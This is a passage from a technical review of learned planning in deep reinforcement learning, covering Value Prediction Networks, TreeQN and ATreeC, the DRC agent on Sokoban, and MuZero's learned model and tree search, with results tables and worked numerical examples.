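| Greedy rule | 8.61 | 7.79 | 7.58 | 7.04 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 7.08 | 7.85 | 6.72 |
| VPN(1) | 8.94 | 7.64 | 7.84 | 7.15 |
| OPN(5) | 9.30 | 8.36 | 7.55 | 6.79 |
| VPN(5) | 9.29 | 8.31 | 8.11 | 7.46 |

An exhaustive search scored only 9.71 in the fixed game, about one point above the greedy rule, which left little room for large differences between the methods. In that game, predicting images and predicting values worked equally well. With random events, the image-based planner fell below the greedy rule. If a goal may move either left or right, a network that predicts one image tends to produce a blurred average of the two outcomes. The value of that average image can differ from the average value of the possible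 images. The VPN can learn the average value directly.

Oh and colleagues also changed the planning depth after training, without changing the weights. Networks trained at depths greater than 2 earned more reward when they planned deeper than they had in training. A network trained to make ten-step predictions but to plan only five steps ahead did best when it planned ten steps ahead. This is good evidence that the agent benefits from the lookahead itself, since nothing else changed between the runs. Training for long plans had a drawback, though, as the same networks did worse when restricted to one step.

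The evidence from Atari games is weaker. The VPN beat DQN on seven of nine games while looking up to half a second ahead. But Oh and colleagues point out that predicting several future rewards might simply have taught the network a better representation, and that the lookahead also improved the targets it learned from.

### A tree inside the network

The VPN built its tree to choose actions and compute training targets, but the estimates it trained came from single sequences without branches. In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) made the tree part of the network, so training adjusts the model for the way the agent uses it.

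TreeQN replaces the last layers of a DQN. From the encoded state it predicts a latent state and a reward for every action, then does the same from each of those states, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of 3, the tree ends in 64 states. Every branch uses the same transition, reward and value functions. The network then passes values back from the leaves to the root:

$$q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma\, \hat v(z'), \qquad \hat v(z) = \begin{cases} v(z) & \text{at a leaf}\\ (1-\lambda)\,v(z) + \lambda\, b\left(q(z,\cdot)\right) & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

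Here $\lambda$ is a fixed number that sets how much the deeper estimates count, and $b$ combines the values of the available actions. The obvious choice for $b$ is the maximum, but then, as in deep value iteration networks, the training signal would reach only the best branch. Farquhar and colleagues use a weighted average in which better actions count for more:

$$b(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

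For example, a tree of depth 2 might have two actions, left and right, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose two actions have values 1.8 and 2.7. Going right gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose actions have values 0.9 and 4.9. With the maximum, the value of left is $1 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 3.43$ and the value of right is $0.9 \times 4.9 = 4.41$. With the weighted average, the values are 3.20 and 4.35. In both cases the agent goes right and gives up the immediate reward.

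ATreeC is the actor-critic version. It turns the action values at the root into probabilities and uses them as the policy. Its critic is a separate linear layer applied directly to the encoded state, so its value estimate does not come from the tree.

Farquhar and colleagues tested both networks on a box-pushing game with 12 boxes, five goals and six obstacles that reduce the score but do not block the way. TreeQN learned faster than DQN and ended with much higher scores, and trees of depth 2 and 3 did better than a tree of depth 1. ATreeC did better still, but depth made little difference to it, partly because its scores were already near the maximum. Researchers later compared ATreeC and other networks with the DRC in Sokoban.

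TreeQN outperformed DQN on eight of nine Atari games. The largest gain was in Seaquest, where TreeQN with depth 1 scored 9,302 and DQN scored 3,465. A DQN with two extra layers, in effect a tree without branches or reward predictions, scored only 3,575, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

Most of the benefit on Atari seems to come from splitting the action value into a reward and a next-state value, which Farquhar and colleagues also found useful across the games. Looking further ahead accounts for little of it. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised the score in six games, by 2% to 14%, and lowered it in three, including Seaquest.

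### Whether the branches match real futures

TreeQN performs the steps of a tree search because its designers built them into the network, but its latent states may not represent the situations its actions would lead to. The ordinary training signal depends only on the accuracy of the action values at the root. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the network could use different parts of its latent space at different levels of the tree, where the shared transition function would in effect perform different computations.

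Farquhar and colleagues tried to make TreeQN's tree match the environment by adding two training objectives. One compared the predicted rewards with the real rewards along the actions that the agent took, and giving it a moderate weight improved the score on Seaquest. The other compared each predicted latent state with the encoding of the state that the agent actually reached. It brought no benefit, so they left it out of the later experiments. In informal trials, training the network to reconstruct future images did not work well.

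When Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trained trees, the values sometimes made intuitive sense, with better sequences of actions scoring higher. But the agent frequently did not take the actions along the highest-scoring branch, though they give no figure for how often. This does not prove that the branch was wrong, since an agent that builds a new tree at every step may have good reasons to change course. Oh and colleagues saw the VPN depart from its first plan for the same reason. Still, a plan should help to predict later behaviour, and TreeQN's highest-scoring branch apparently predicted it poorly. TreeQN is built so that the tree influences the next action, but there is little evidence that the tree contains a plan beyond that action.

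A later comparison found that TreeQN also generalised poorly. Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, trained agents on 1,000 recorded journeys out of a hall with two exits and tested them on halls with one exit, where the way out can be longer. The success rate of TreeQN with depth 2 fell from 95.4% to 51.8%, only slightly better than that of a model-free network, which fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. The success rate of their own network, D-TSN, stayed at 99%.

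D-TSN also trains its model through the search, but it extends one promising leaf at a time, usually ten times per decision, instead of growing the whole tree. A full tree grows exponentially with depth, and TreeQN ran out of memory at depth 3 on the hardware used. TreeQN's shallow tree is unlikely to fully explain its failure, because D-TSN still succeeded 96.6% of the time with only five extensions, which allow at most five moves of lookahead. D-TSN also had training objectives that tied its predicted rewards and latent states to observed ones. Without them it succeeded 91.1% of the time, so this kind of grounding helped D-TSN even though it had not helped TreeQN.

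Mittal and Lee also ran the same kind of search over a model trained separately from it. With ten extensions, this agent solved 86.9% of the one-exit halls, but with 50 it solved only 80.4% because errors in the model built up. D-TSN, by contrast, improved slightly with more search. Training a model inside the search evidently makes it safer to search with. Researchers building newer systems are still cautious about deep imagined sequences. For example, *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) describes a tree search over a learned model that keeps its sequences short so that prediction errors do not accumulate.

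The search procedure can also be learned. Monte Carlo tree search explores promising branches by repeated simulation. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) replaced its handwritten rules for choosing, evaluating and updating branches with neural networks that pass vectors up the tree. The network used the true rules of Sokoban as its model and learned to imitate moves from a much longer conventional search. With 25 simulations per move it solved 84% of levels, compared with about 65% for a conventional search that used learned policy and value networks. MuZero, in 2019, instead combined a handwritten search with a learned model.

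## The repeated ConvLSTM agent of 2019

The networks of 2016 to 2018 each had part of a planning algorithm built into their layers. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind built the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) from standard components, without a planning algorithm, and trained it with model-free reinforcement learning. They compared it with value iteration networks, ATreeC and several ordinary networks. Most of their experiments used the puzzle game Sokoban.

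### Sokoban and its level sets

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it if the square beyond is empty. It cannot pull boxes. The level is complete when every box is on a target.

Because the agent cannot pull, it cannot undo some of its moves. A box in a corner stays there. A box against a wall can only slide along it, because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push the box away. Suppose one target is in a corner, box A is against a wall that leads to that target and no other, and box B is in the open. If the agent pushes B into the corner, it gets the reward for covering a target but can no longer solve the level, because A cannot reach any other target. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to take A into account before it pushes B.

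*AI planning in the imagination* (2023) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This result applies to the general game, in which boards can be any size. Guez and colleagues used boards of 10 × 10 squares, including a border of wall, with four boxes. The agent earned 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box on to a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. It had 120 steps per level. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the median solution in the easiest training set takes 30 steps.

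A program generated the levels at random, so an agent could not solve new ones by memorising solutions. Guez and colleagues published three sets of levels, known as Boxoban. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels. The medium set has 450,000 training levels, all newly generated ones that a small trained DRC failed to solve in ten attempts. To make the hard set, they trained a larger DRC on a mixture of the unfiltered and medium sets and kept 3,332 further levels that it also failed to solve in ten attempts. "Hard" in this literature therefore means hard for a DRC, and a person or a search program might rank the levels differently.

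### How the network computes

The DRC receives the board as an 80 × 80 pixel image. An encoder with two convolutional layers reduces it to a 10 × 10 grid with 32 numbers at each position, so each position corresponds to one square of the board.

The encoded image goes to a stack of $D$ memory layers, each a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM). An ordinary LSTM keeps one gated memory vector, whereas a ConvLSTM keeps a separate one for every square and computes the gates by convolution, from the 3 × 3 patch around the square. At each tick, a layer updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$ as follows:

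$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The forget gate $f$, input gate $i$ and output gate $o$ lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The layer computes the gates and the proposed content $u$ from the encoded image, the output of the layer below and its own output at the previous tick. For example, if a memory entry is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and $\tanh(u)$ is 0.8, then the new entry is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2.2$.

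The top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer, and the stack runs again with the same weights. Each pass through the stack is a tick, and the network runs $N$ ticks per action. DRC(3,3) has three layers with separate weights and runs each one three times before every move, for a total of nine layer applications. The memory also carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

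A shortcut called pool-and-inject spreads information faster than 3 × 3 convolutions can. It takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, passes them through a linear layer and gives the result to every square at the next tick. After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded image, flattens the result and passes it through a layer of 256 units. From that layer's output, the policy head computes a probability for each action and the critic head estimates the state value.

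Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method, in which 200 copies of the agent played in parallel. Write $x_{\le t}$ for the observations up to time $t$ and $g_t$ for the discounted return that followed. The policy's weights then move in the direction

$$\left(g_t - v(x_{\le t})\right)\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid x_{\le t})$$

with the critic's estimate $v$ as the baseline. No term in the training objective rewards the network for predicting the next observation.

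The DRC has no reward map, transition model, tree or step that takes a maximum over actions, but its design suits grid puzzles. A convolution applies the same rule to every square, as Sokoban does, and 3 × 3 patches fit a game in which each move affects only nearby squares. The memory is laid out like the board. The DRC resembles the gated path planning network of 2018 in these respects, but adds a stack of layers and a memory that lasts between moves.

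The agent's performance depended on the spatial layout of its memory. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, whose memory is a flat vector, the share of levels solved fell from 99% to 74%. Removing other components had less effect. Without pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same score, and without the feedback from top to bottom, its scores varied more and ended slightly lower.

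### Levels solved

The table gives the share of unfiltered Sokoban test levels that each network solved after 20 million and one billion training steps. The ResNet is a very deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent, learns to predict future images and passes imagined sequences to its policy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
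|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 2.1 | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 2.2 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 | 12% | 56% |

The DRC's advantage was clearest early in training, when it solved more than three times as many levels as any other network. By the end, an ordinary ResNet was only three points behind, though it had 26 times as many parameters.

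The two networks with the most explicit planning structure came last. The VIN's structure fits Sokoban badly. It computes one value per square, which is enough when the state is just the agent's position, but Sokoban's state also includes the boxes. On an empty 8 × 8 floor, there are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and the agent. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the VIN's result, since Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings and averaged the five best runs.

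I2A's score is lower than the 90% in its original paper. Guez and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, since the original agent trained on new levels throughout and started with a pretrained model. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported that its model-free baselines solved less than 60% of levels after a billion steps. The 2019 CNN solved 92%, so at least part of the earlier baselines' difficulty came from their particular networks and training methods, and the Sokoban results were weaker evidence for explicit imagination than they had seemed.

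The VIN's structure suits a 32 × 32 grid world where the agent only has to reach a goal without stepping on an obstacle. After one million steps, the VIN solved 80% of levels, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a CNN. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99%, the VIN 97% and the CNN 90%. The VIN had about 20,000 parameters and the DRC 4.4 million, although the VIN also received the agent's position directly. Built-in value iteration let the VIN learn from much less experience here, but did not give it a higher final score than the DRC.

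The DRC also did well outside these two tasks. In Boxworld, the agent collects coloured keys to open boxes and can get stuck by using a key on the wrong box. After 200 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%. The DRC also achieved the best scores of the time on three of five Atari games.

Guez and colleagues then varied the numbers of layers and ticks while keeping nine layer applications per move. DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which applies nine different layers once each, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up performing about as well. When they trained both on medium levels, DRC(9,1) eventually did better, solving 94% after a billion steps to DRC(3,3)'s 91.5%. Repeating a computation within each move is evidently not essential, though DRC(9,1) still reuses its weights and memory from one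 move to the next.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

In the test of data efficiency, Guez and colleagues compared each network's score on its training levels with its score on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has a single memory layer and makes one tick per move. The larger network overfitted much less, even though it has about 300,000 more parameters. The pattern was similar when both networks learned to imitate an expert.

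With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains enough easy levels to lead the agent gradually towards harder ones. Their test measures how many different puzzles the agent needs, not how much experience it needs, because the agent replayed the small sets many times.

They also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven. At seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3), which still solved over 90% of levels, and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1). It had fallen by 34% for the original I2A in the same test.

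### Extra time and explicit search

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra thinking time helped agents trained on unfiltered levels solve medium ones. Five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 levels, improved by about 5% when given up to ten extra steps at the start, but a flat LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight drop beyond 16.

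Extra steps are unlikely to help only by giving information time to cross the board. DRC(3,3) applies nine convolutional layers per move, so information about a wall can already travel nine squares, and the playable area is only eight squares wide. Following a winding corridor would take longer, however. The memory is also empty at the start of a level, and a few extra steps might let it settle into a more useful state without any planning. The flat LSTM also starts with an empty memory and gains nothing from extra steps, but it is a poor control because it plays so much worse.

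The comparison with explicit search used the hard levels, which put the DRC at a disadvantage because another DRC had already failed them. A DRC(9,1) solved 80% of these levels in under 48 minutes. Levin tree search, which explores a tree of possible moves under the guidance of a trained policy, solved 94% in ten hours with a weaker network, a DRC(1,1), as its guide. The search therefore solved more levels but took more than twelve times as long. Even allowing for the choice of levels, the network's computation in nine layers per move does not replace a long search on the most difficult puzzles.

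### From behaviour to planning

Guez and colleagues conclude that the DRC learns an approximate planning algorithm suited to the domain and spreads the computation over many steps. Their results support this conclusion under their behavioural standard, which judges an agent by its foresight rather than its mechanism, but provide much less evidence about what happens inside the network.

One reason for caution is that the ResNet solved 96% of the unfiltered levels even though it has no memory between moves and must work everything out again from each new image. The small DRC(1,1) used to select the medium levels is a more striking case. Guez and colleagues reset its memory at every time step, so it chose each move in one pass through one memory layer, yet it solved about 95% of the easy levels. It might do some rudimentary planning in that pass, but it seems more likely that most unfiltered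 levels can be solved with learned rules about which pushes are safe. If so, a score of 99% on this set is weak evidence of planning.

The medium levels are more informative because the memoryless network repeatedly failed them. The best DRC eventually solved 95% of them, so added depth and memory seem to add something that a quick reaction to the image cannot. This comparison is not entirely fair either, because the best DRC had trained on medium levels and the memoryless network had not.

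Generalisation does not distinguish planning from good heuristics. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner without a target" works on unseen levels, and with seven boxes as well as with four. A convolutional network that learns the rule in one place applies it everywhere. Success on new levels rules out memorisation, but an agent with many such rules would also succeed.

The benefit of extra thinking time is harder to explain this way, because a fixed rule gives the same answer each time it is applied to the same image, but a rule that builds on its own results could explain it. A network could mark a corner as a dead end, then mark the squares from which a box can only reach that corner, and continue outwards. More steps would improve its map of safe squares even if it never represented a sequence of moves. Whether this counts as planning is partly a matter of definition, and we can't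 tell from the number of levels solved whether the DRC does it.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to go further without examining the network's activations in detail. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor could also see the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most. Access to the hidden state brought a moderate improvement for the DRC, but the improvement was also moderate for IMPALA, a model-free agent they had classed as non-planning.

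They offer two explanations. The hidden states may contain plans, or they may only describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. Finding out which is right requires interpreting the activations, as other researchers did in 2024 and 2025 when they found plans in the DRC.

### Later comparisons in Sokoban

MuZero, DeepMind's agent that searches with a learned model, is a useful comparison because it certainly plans. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) compared published and new results at an early stage of training. Their agent, also called Thinker, takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model before each real move and learns how to use them. Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model.

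| Agent | 20 million frames | 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, trained again | 68% | 92% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

The MuZero figures come from the early part of a longer run, which is why MuZero looks much worse than the DRC. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), who supplied the figures, found in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that MuZero eventually solved a median of 97% of levels with 25 simulations per move. That is close to the original DRC's 99% and about the same as the 97.3% that Bush and colleagues obtained from a DRC after 250 million steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes DRC(3,3) as rivalling MuZero in Sokoban, which is fair for the final scores, although the DRC is far ahead early in training.

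Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC(3,1) to build the part of MuZero that predicts the next latent state in Sokoban. Both agents therefore relied on the same kind of spatial memory, so comparing them is not a clean test of model-free against model-based learning.

MuZero's slow start may also have more to do with how it learns its model than with planning. In the Thinker experiments, training the model to predict future images was critical, and a model without that objective, like MuZero's, did worse. When Chung, Niekum and Krueger gave MuZero a world model that predicted images, it did better than the MuZero in the earlier table. They trained all their agents for 25 million steps, and Thinker again came first. Training on one graphics processor took about seven days for MuZero, three for Thinker and two for the DRC.

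More recent work has returned to repeating a general-purpose network. On Boxoban, the transformer in *Looped Actor* solved about twice as many levels as a transformer with 16 times as many parameters and no repetition. It stops looping once its action probabilities settle, and in the levels it solves, it uses more loops when more pushes remain. The large benefit from repetition seems to conflict with the good results of DRC(9,1), which does not repeat its layers within a move. Memory may explain the difference. Every standard DRC has recurrence across moves, and *Looped Actor* cites a 2026 finding by Anokhin and colleagues that this recurrence reduces the depth a network needs within each move in Sokoban.

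## MuZero, 2019

DeepMind introduced MuZero in the same year as the DRC, and Arthur Guez worked on both. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) kept AlphaZero's tree search but replaced the rules of the game with a neural network.

AlphaZero's search used a simulator of the game's rules to get the position after each imagined move, the list of legal moves there, and the result if the game had ended. MuZero's search has no simulator. The program checks which moves are legal in the current position, but deeper in the tree it allows every move, and the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same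 result.

### Three learned functions

The representation function $h$ encodes the observations so far as a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy $p$ and a state value $v$:

$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

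Superscripts show the number of imagined steps. The program can apply $g$ repeatedly to follow any sequence of actions without acting in the real game. The function is deterministic, so it predicts a single outcome even when the real outcome depends partly on chance.

MuZero computes action values during the search by combining $g$ with $v$. No part of the network outputs these values, and the policy $p$ is only a first guess at which moves are worth searching.

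For Atari games, $h$ receives the last 32 frames, each 96 × 96 pixels, with the last 32 actions, and compresses them into a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers at each position. For Go, the grid is 19 × 19, one position for each point on the board, and the program passes a move to $g$ as an extra layer with a 1 where the stone goes. The numbers have no prescribed meaning, but the designers laid them out like the board, as in the DRC.

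### The training loss

The program picks a moment $t$ in a recorded game, encodes the observations up to that point, and feeds $g$ the $K$ actions that the agent actually took next. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K$ to 5. The loss compares the predictions at each imagined step with what happened at the corresponding real step:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r\left(u_{t+k}, r_t^k\right) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^v\left(G_{t+k}, v_t^k\right) + \ell^p\left(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k\right)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

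Here $u_{t+k}$ is the real reward, and $\pi_{t+k}$ is the policy the tree search produced when the agent reached step $t+k$. The last term penalizes large weights. This version comes from the supplement to the 2020 *Nature* article, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. The 2019 paper started the reward sum at $k=0$, before any imagined move has earned a reward.

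In board games the value target $G$ is the final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In Atari it adds up the next ten real rewards and fills in the rest with the value $\nu$ that the search estimated at the tenth step:

$$G_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

Suppose the agent moved left, jumped and moved right, and earned one point for the jump. The model gets the observations up to the start of this sequence and the three actions. Training pushes its three reward predictions towards 0, 1 and 0, and pushes its value and policy predictions after the third step towards the return and the search policy recorded at that point.

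The loss has no term for reconstructing the screen after the third step from the latent state. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, it also has no term for making the imagined latent state $z_t^3$ match $h(o_1,\dots,o_{t+3})$, the encoding of what the agent later saw. The two vectors have the same policy and value targets, so $f$ should give similar outputs for both, but they can otherwise differ. The later screen affects training only indirectly, because the search that produced the policy target started from it.

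The latent state may therefore leave out anything that does not affect rewards, values or policies, such as a decorative background. The loss does not force the network to discard such details, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network keeps them. Grimm and colleagues later worked out formally when such a loss is enough for planning.

### A search in numbers

Before each real move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search from $z^0$. Each node of the tree is a latent state, and each branch is an action. For every branch the program stores a visit count $N$, a running average $Q$ of the returns found through it, and the network's prior probability $p$. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the branch with the highest score:

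$$Q(z,a) + p(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as an action's own visits increase. With the published constants, $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the final bracket stays close to 1.25 even after 800 simulations.

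When the simulation takes a branch that has no latent state yet, the program calls $g$ once to create one and $f$ once to evaluate it. AlphaZero also evaluates a new state with one network call, and neither program plays the imagined game out to the end. The program then passes the leaf's value back up the path, adding the rewards along the way. The first action receives the same kind of multi-step return as in the Predictron, but with a fixed discount. For a leaf at depth 1, this is $r + \gamma v(z^1)$, the one-step lookahead that turns a state value into an action value. Schrittwieser (2020) writes the score in these terms in *MuZero Intuition*. The full program also rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree, because Atari scores differ so much in size.

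In this example, the root has two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. The network gives left a prior of 0.6 and right a prior of 0.4. Going right from the root earns a reward of 0.2, and no other move earns anything. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the example skips the rescaling. The first simulation begins with a tie, which goes to left because it has the higher prior.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Leaf value | Return at root |
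|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.500 | left, left | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.529 | 0.707 | right | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.609 | 1.173 | right, left | 0.7 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 1.087 | right, left, left | 0.8 | 0.783 |

The first simulation creates the state to the left, which has a value of 0.3, so the estimate for left becomes $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. In the second simulation, left scores $0.27 + 0.6 \times 1.25 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.645$, still higher than right, so the search goes one move deeper there. The new state has a value of only 0.1, which lowers the average for left to 0.176.

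Because of that drop and left's two visits, right scores higher than left in the third comparison, although the search has not tried it yet. Its new state has a value of 0.6, so the return is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.74$. The last two simulations follow the same branch deeper and reach slightly better states.

The search ends with action values of about 0.18 for left and 0.76 for right. The visit counts are 2 and 3, which gives a policy of 40% left and 60% right, the reverse of the prior. These percentages become the target $\pi_t$ for the network's policy. The next search from a similar position will probably favour right from the first simulation.

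The agent also uses these counts to choose its real move, taking each action with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$. In Atari, the temperature $T$ started at 1 and fell to 0.5 and then 0.25 during training. In the example, this would raise the probability of going right from 60% to 69% and then 84%.

Training can improve the policy even though its target comes partly from the same network. Schrittwieser explained in reply to a reader's question that the search combines many value estimates, which usually produces a better policy than the network's first guess. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes two nested loops, in which the search improves the policy locally and training then makes the improvement permanent. Training also uses real rewards and game results, so the network does not learn only from its own estimates.

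### What training supplies

Training sets the weights of $h$, $g$ and $f$. Engineers designed the rest, including the tree, the scoring formula, the averaging of returns and the use of visit counts as a policy, and chose the number of simulations. MuZero is therefore not an example of a network that discovers search during training. Without the search code, the network could predict the results of a move but would have no procedure for comparing several moves.

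TreeQN's search was also designed by people, but its training signal flowed back through the branches of the tree. In MuZero the signal flows only along the sequence of actions that the agent took, and the search affects training through the targets. Many latent states in a search tree follow moves that the agent never made, and no loss ever corrected the predictions for those moves. The search therefore relies on the model generalising from moves that the agent did make. He, Moerland and colleagues later tested this generalisation in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023).

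MuZero clearly searches by the definition of Taufeeque and colleagues, and a programmer can print the tree and watch each step. However, most of what makes it a search lies outside the latent states. A probe trained on a single latent state could recover a state value and a policy, because $f$ computes both from it. The latent state holds no record of the other branches, whose returns and visit counts the program stores in ordinary memory. The DRC has no such program, so any comparison between plans would have to take place in the network's activations.

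### Board games and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero for each game, with 800 simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi and 50 in Atari. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although it searched without the games' rules and used a smaller network at each node (16 residual blocks instead of 20). For each board game, 1,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games and 16 trained the network.

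The Atari tests covered 57 games. In the following table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is that of a human tester. MuZero Reanalyze is a variant of MuZero that learns from less experience, and all the other agents are model-free.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| Ape-X | 434% | 1,696% | 22.8 billion |
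| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |
| LASER | 431% | – | 200 million |
| Rainbow | 231% | – | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 games. Its median lead is modest, and a few enormous scores, such as 28,487% in Time Pilot, inflate the mean. The advantage is larger with 200 million frames. MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search at each point in old recordings with the latest network, which produces better targets from the same experience. It used the new search policies as targets in 80% of its updates.

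MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. Montezuma's Revenge gives its first reward only after a long series of correct moves. A model that learns about the game through rewards probably cannot guide the search to a reward the agent has never collected.

The scores for single games also need some caution. MuZero's listed score in Q\*bert is 72,276, far below R2D2's 408,850, but its average over ten separate training runs was 237,394, with a standard deviation of 193,266. Scores in Ms. Pac-Man, which Schrittwieser and colleagues used for several further experiments, varied much less between runs.

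### More simulations

In Go, MuZero got stronger with more search time. Although it trained with about 0.1 seconds per move, it matched AlphaZero's search, which used the exact rules, when both had 10 seconds. A later summary, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), reports a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points when search time rose from 0.1 to 50 seconds. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead should score about 99.7% against the weaker player.

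This is strong evidence that search over latent states can work without reconstructed positions, but it does not show that each latent state accurately represents a position. Every call to $g$ passes the latent state through another 16 residual blocks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may give MuZero a deeper understanding of the position. Some of the benefit of a longer search could come from this extra processing.

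In Atari, by contrast, the average score rose only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100 and then fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. The agent still played well with a single simulation, when it followed the network's policy alone. They infer that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

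Played this way, MuZero resembles the borderline case that Guez and colleagues left open, a network that has learned to imitate a planner but does no explicit lookahead. Its good play is then evidence about the planner that trained it, but little evidence of whether the network itself looks ahead.

Search made more difference during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained versions on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested each with 50. Versions trained with more simulations learned faster and finished with higher scores. Even six simulations were enough to learn a good policy, though that is too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions. The network's prior and its ability to generalise evidently make up for some of the missing search.

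Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man without search, using Q-learning, a standard model-free method. It matched R2D2's score but learned more slowly than MuZero, and its final score was far lower than MuZero's. Because the comparison changes the training targets and removes the search at the same time, it does not isolate the learned model's contribution. Hamrick and colleagues later varied these parts separately.

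### Later systems

The design is still in use. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* extended it to large and continuous action spaces by searching over a sample of the actions, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) applied it to continuous control with little data. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand the tree in parallel, and *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) runs the same kind of search in a model shared by many tasks. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) repeats the search several times at each state and carries the best action found so far into the next round.

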